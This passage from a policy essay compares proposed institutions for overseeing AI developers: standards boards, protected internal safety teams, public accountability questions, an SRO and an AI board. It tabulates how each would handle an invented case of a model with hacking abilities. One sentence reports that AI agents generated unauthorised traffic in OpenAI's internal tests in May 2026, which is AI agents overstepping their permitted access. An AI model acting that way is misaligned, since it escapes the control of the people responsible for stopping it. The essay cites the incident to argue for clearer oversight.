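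His precedent is accounting. In 1973 the profession's bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was what he calls "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the standard-setters worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. A group of public regulators later gained a veto over who could join the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, so this design might reassure the allies who would distrust an American SRO.

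The precedent also shows that private standards depend on public power. The club reformed only under pressure from the SEC, and companies must follow its standards because governments require them to. Politicians can also influence such a board. In March 2009 members of Congress berated the head of the American accounting standards board over how banks had to value troubled assets, and three weeks later the board relaxed its rules.

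Auditors whom a company hires can be lenient too. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while Enron was paying it millions. AI auditors would also have a harder job than accountants, because there is no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. They could confirm that a company had run every test in the standard and still miss a danger that the standard didn't test for.

### Two designs without a regulator

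AI companies could copy the Fed's protections without waiting for Congress. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes giving companies' internal safety teams protection from dismissal and funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. At OpenAI in 2024, the chief executive appointed the members of the group that reviewed safety findings, and the board relied on that group for its information. Caputo proposes that the board ratify these appointments.

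Such a team would see a model long before any outside examiner. The Supreme Court's ruling on presidential control would not affect it, because its members would be private employees. But the team's protection would depend on the strength of the board. OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but within days he returned and the board was replaced. Caputo acknowledges that companies would still need outside regulation.

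Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with something even smaller. They would have every developer publicly answer three questions:

- Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for approving it?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A small independent body would publish its verdict on each answer and update it every six months. To pass, an answer would need to give a named person, a date, and a number that someone else could measure. It would also need to identify a power to stop that someone had used or tested, or admit that no one had. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

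A company could publish its answers next week without revealing anything about its models' abilities, and the answers could expose a weakness. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in its internal tests, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. If OpenAI had been required to name the person who could stop those tests, it might have found out sooner that nobody was clearly responsible.

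The judging body would have no power to stop a company, which could give excellent answers and then release a dangerous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues see it as a first step. Later, companies would sign contracts letting outside supervisors, paid from a pooled fund, halt large training runs or risky releases. The researchers concede that a contract would not constrain an unwilling company and that lasting oversight needs a law.

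### The same model under each institution

The table shows who would have handled the hacking model from the invented case under each plan. In that case, the AI board at first released the model only to approved defenders. A dash marks a point too unclear to fill in, and the SRO row combines Hassabis's review period with Thomas's other rules.

| Institution | Who decides on release | How fast | Who can overrule | Who pays |
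|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company | When it chooses | Nobody | The company |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | The company, unless the government blocks release after an outside test | — | Courts, or a president who replaces the agency's head | — |
| OpenAI's testing centre | The company, after a public test | By a legal deadline, or untested if the centre misses it | Nobody | Congress |
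| Altman's international forum | The company, while it remains certified | — | Members, by cutting off models and markets | — |
| SRO | The SRO's staff, then its board | Up to 30 days | The supervising agency, then a federal court | Computing providers and their customers |
| Sanders and Casar's department | The department's head | Only after the department has written its rules | The president | Presumably Congress |
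| Gadinis's standards board | The company, with auditors checking its process | — | Nobody | Presumably the companies, through a foundation and audit fees |
| Caputo's safety unit | The company's leaders, on the unit's advice | — | The company's board | A protected fund within the company |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' judging body | The company | When it chooses, with a verdict on its answers every six months | Nobody | — |
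| AI board | The board's seven members | 24 days | Courts, Congress and, unless the law protects members, the president | A levy on developers |

Under most of these plans, the company could sell the model to everyone in March, even if it had to publish a bad test result first. Only the aviation-style agency, the SRO, the cabinet department and the AI board would have a clear power to hold it back. The SRO's 30-day review would be long enough to find the danger but too short for 50 days of repairs, so the SRO would also need the power to set conditions on release.

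The fourth column leaves out export controls because the government could use them under any of these plans, as it did against Anthropic's models in June. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls this power a "kill switch" and warns that an administration that kept it would ignore any new system Congress created. Congress could require the government to go through the new institution before using export controls, except in an emergency lasting a few days. A president would resist that limit, with some reason, because an attack might come from abroad and the evidence might be secret.

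### Could the institutions work together?

An AI board could supervise an SRO. The SRO would hire the expensive engineers, draft the tests and examine the companies, while the board would approve the rules, hear appeals and decide whether to block a model. The board could still block a model if the industry captured the SRO, and the SRO would keep its staff and test results if the president replaced the board's members with friends of the industry.

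This would fail if the president and the companies wanted the same thing. A president who wanted fast growth and developers who wanted to sell could weaken both bodies at once, and neither would have a reason to object. The testing office under Congress discussed earlier would help most then, because it could publish a bad result that the SRO and the board both preferred to ignore. But the three bodies would compete for the same few testers. If each took 30 days in turn, the reviews would take three months, so the bodies would have to share one set of tests and review each model at the same time.

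Gadinis's standards could strengthen an agency like Amodei's. If the law barred the government from blocking a model that met the published standard unless new evidence emerged, a president would find it harder to punish one company or excuse another. The agency would give the standard legal force, which a private board cannot do alone.

Congress could also build the institutions in stages. Thomas suggests the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that allows some cooperation between competitors, to sponsor a voluntary version of the SRO now. The government could then buy only from companies that met the SRO's standards. The auditors the Accord's signatories are hiring could use the same standards, which would make their reports comparable and answer part of Wheeler's criticism.

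The voluntary stage might never end. Companies could cite their auditors as proof that no law was necessary, and under Hassabis's plan someone would have to decide when the process had been shown to work. Congress could instead set the date in advance, making membership compulsory after 18 months unless opponents persuaded both houses to vote for a delay and the president to agree.
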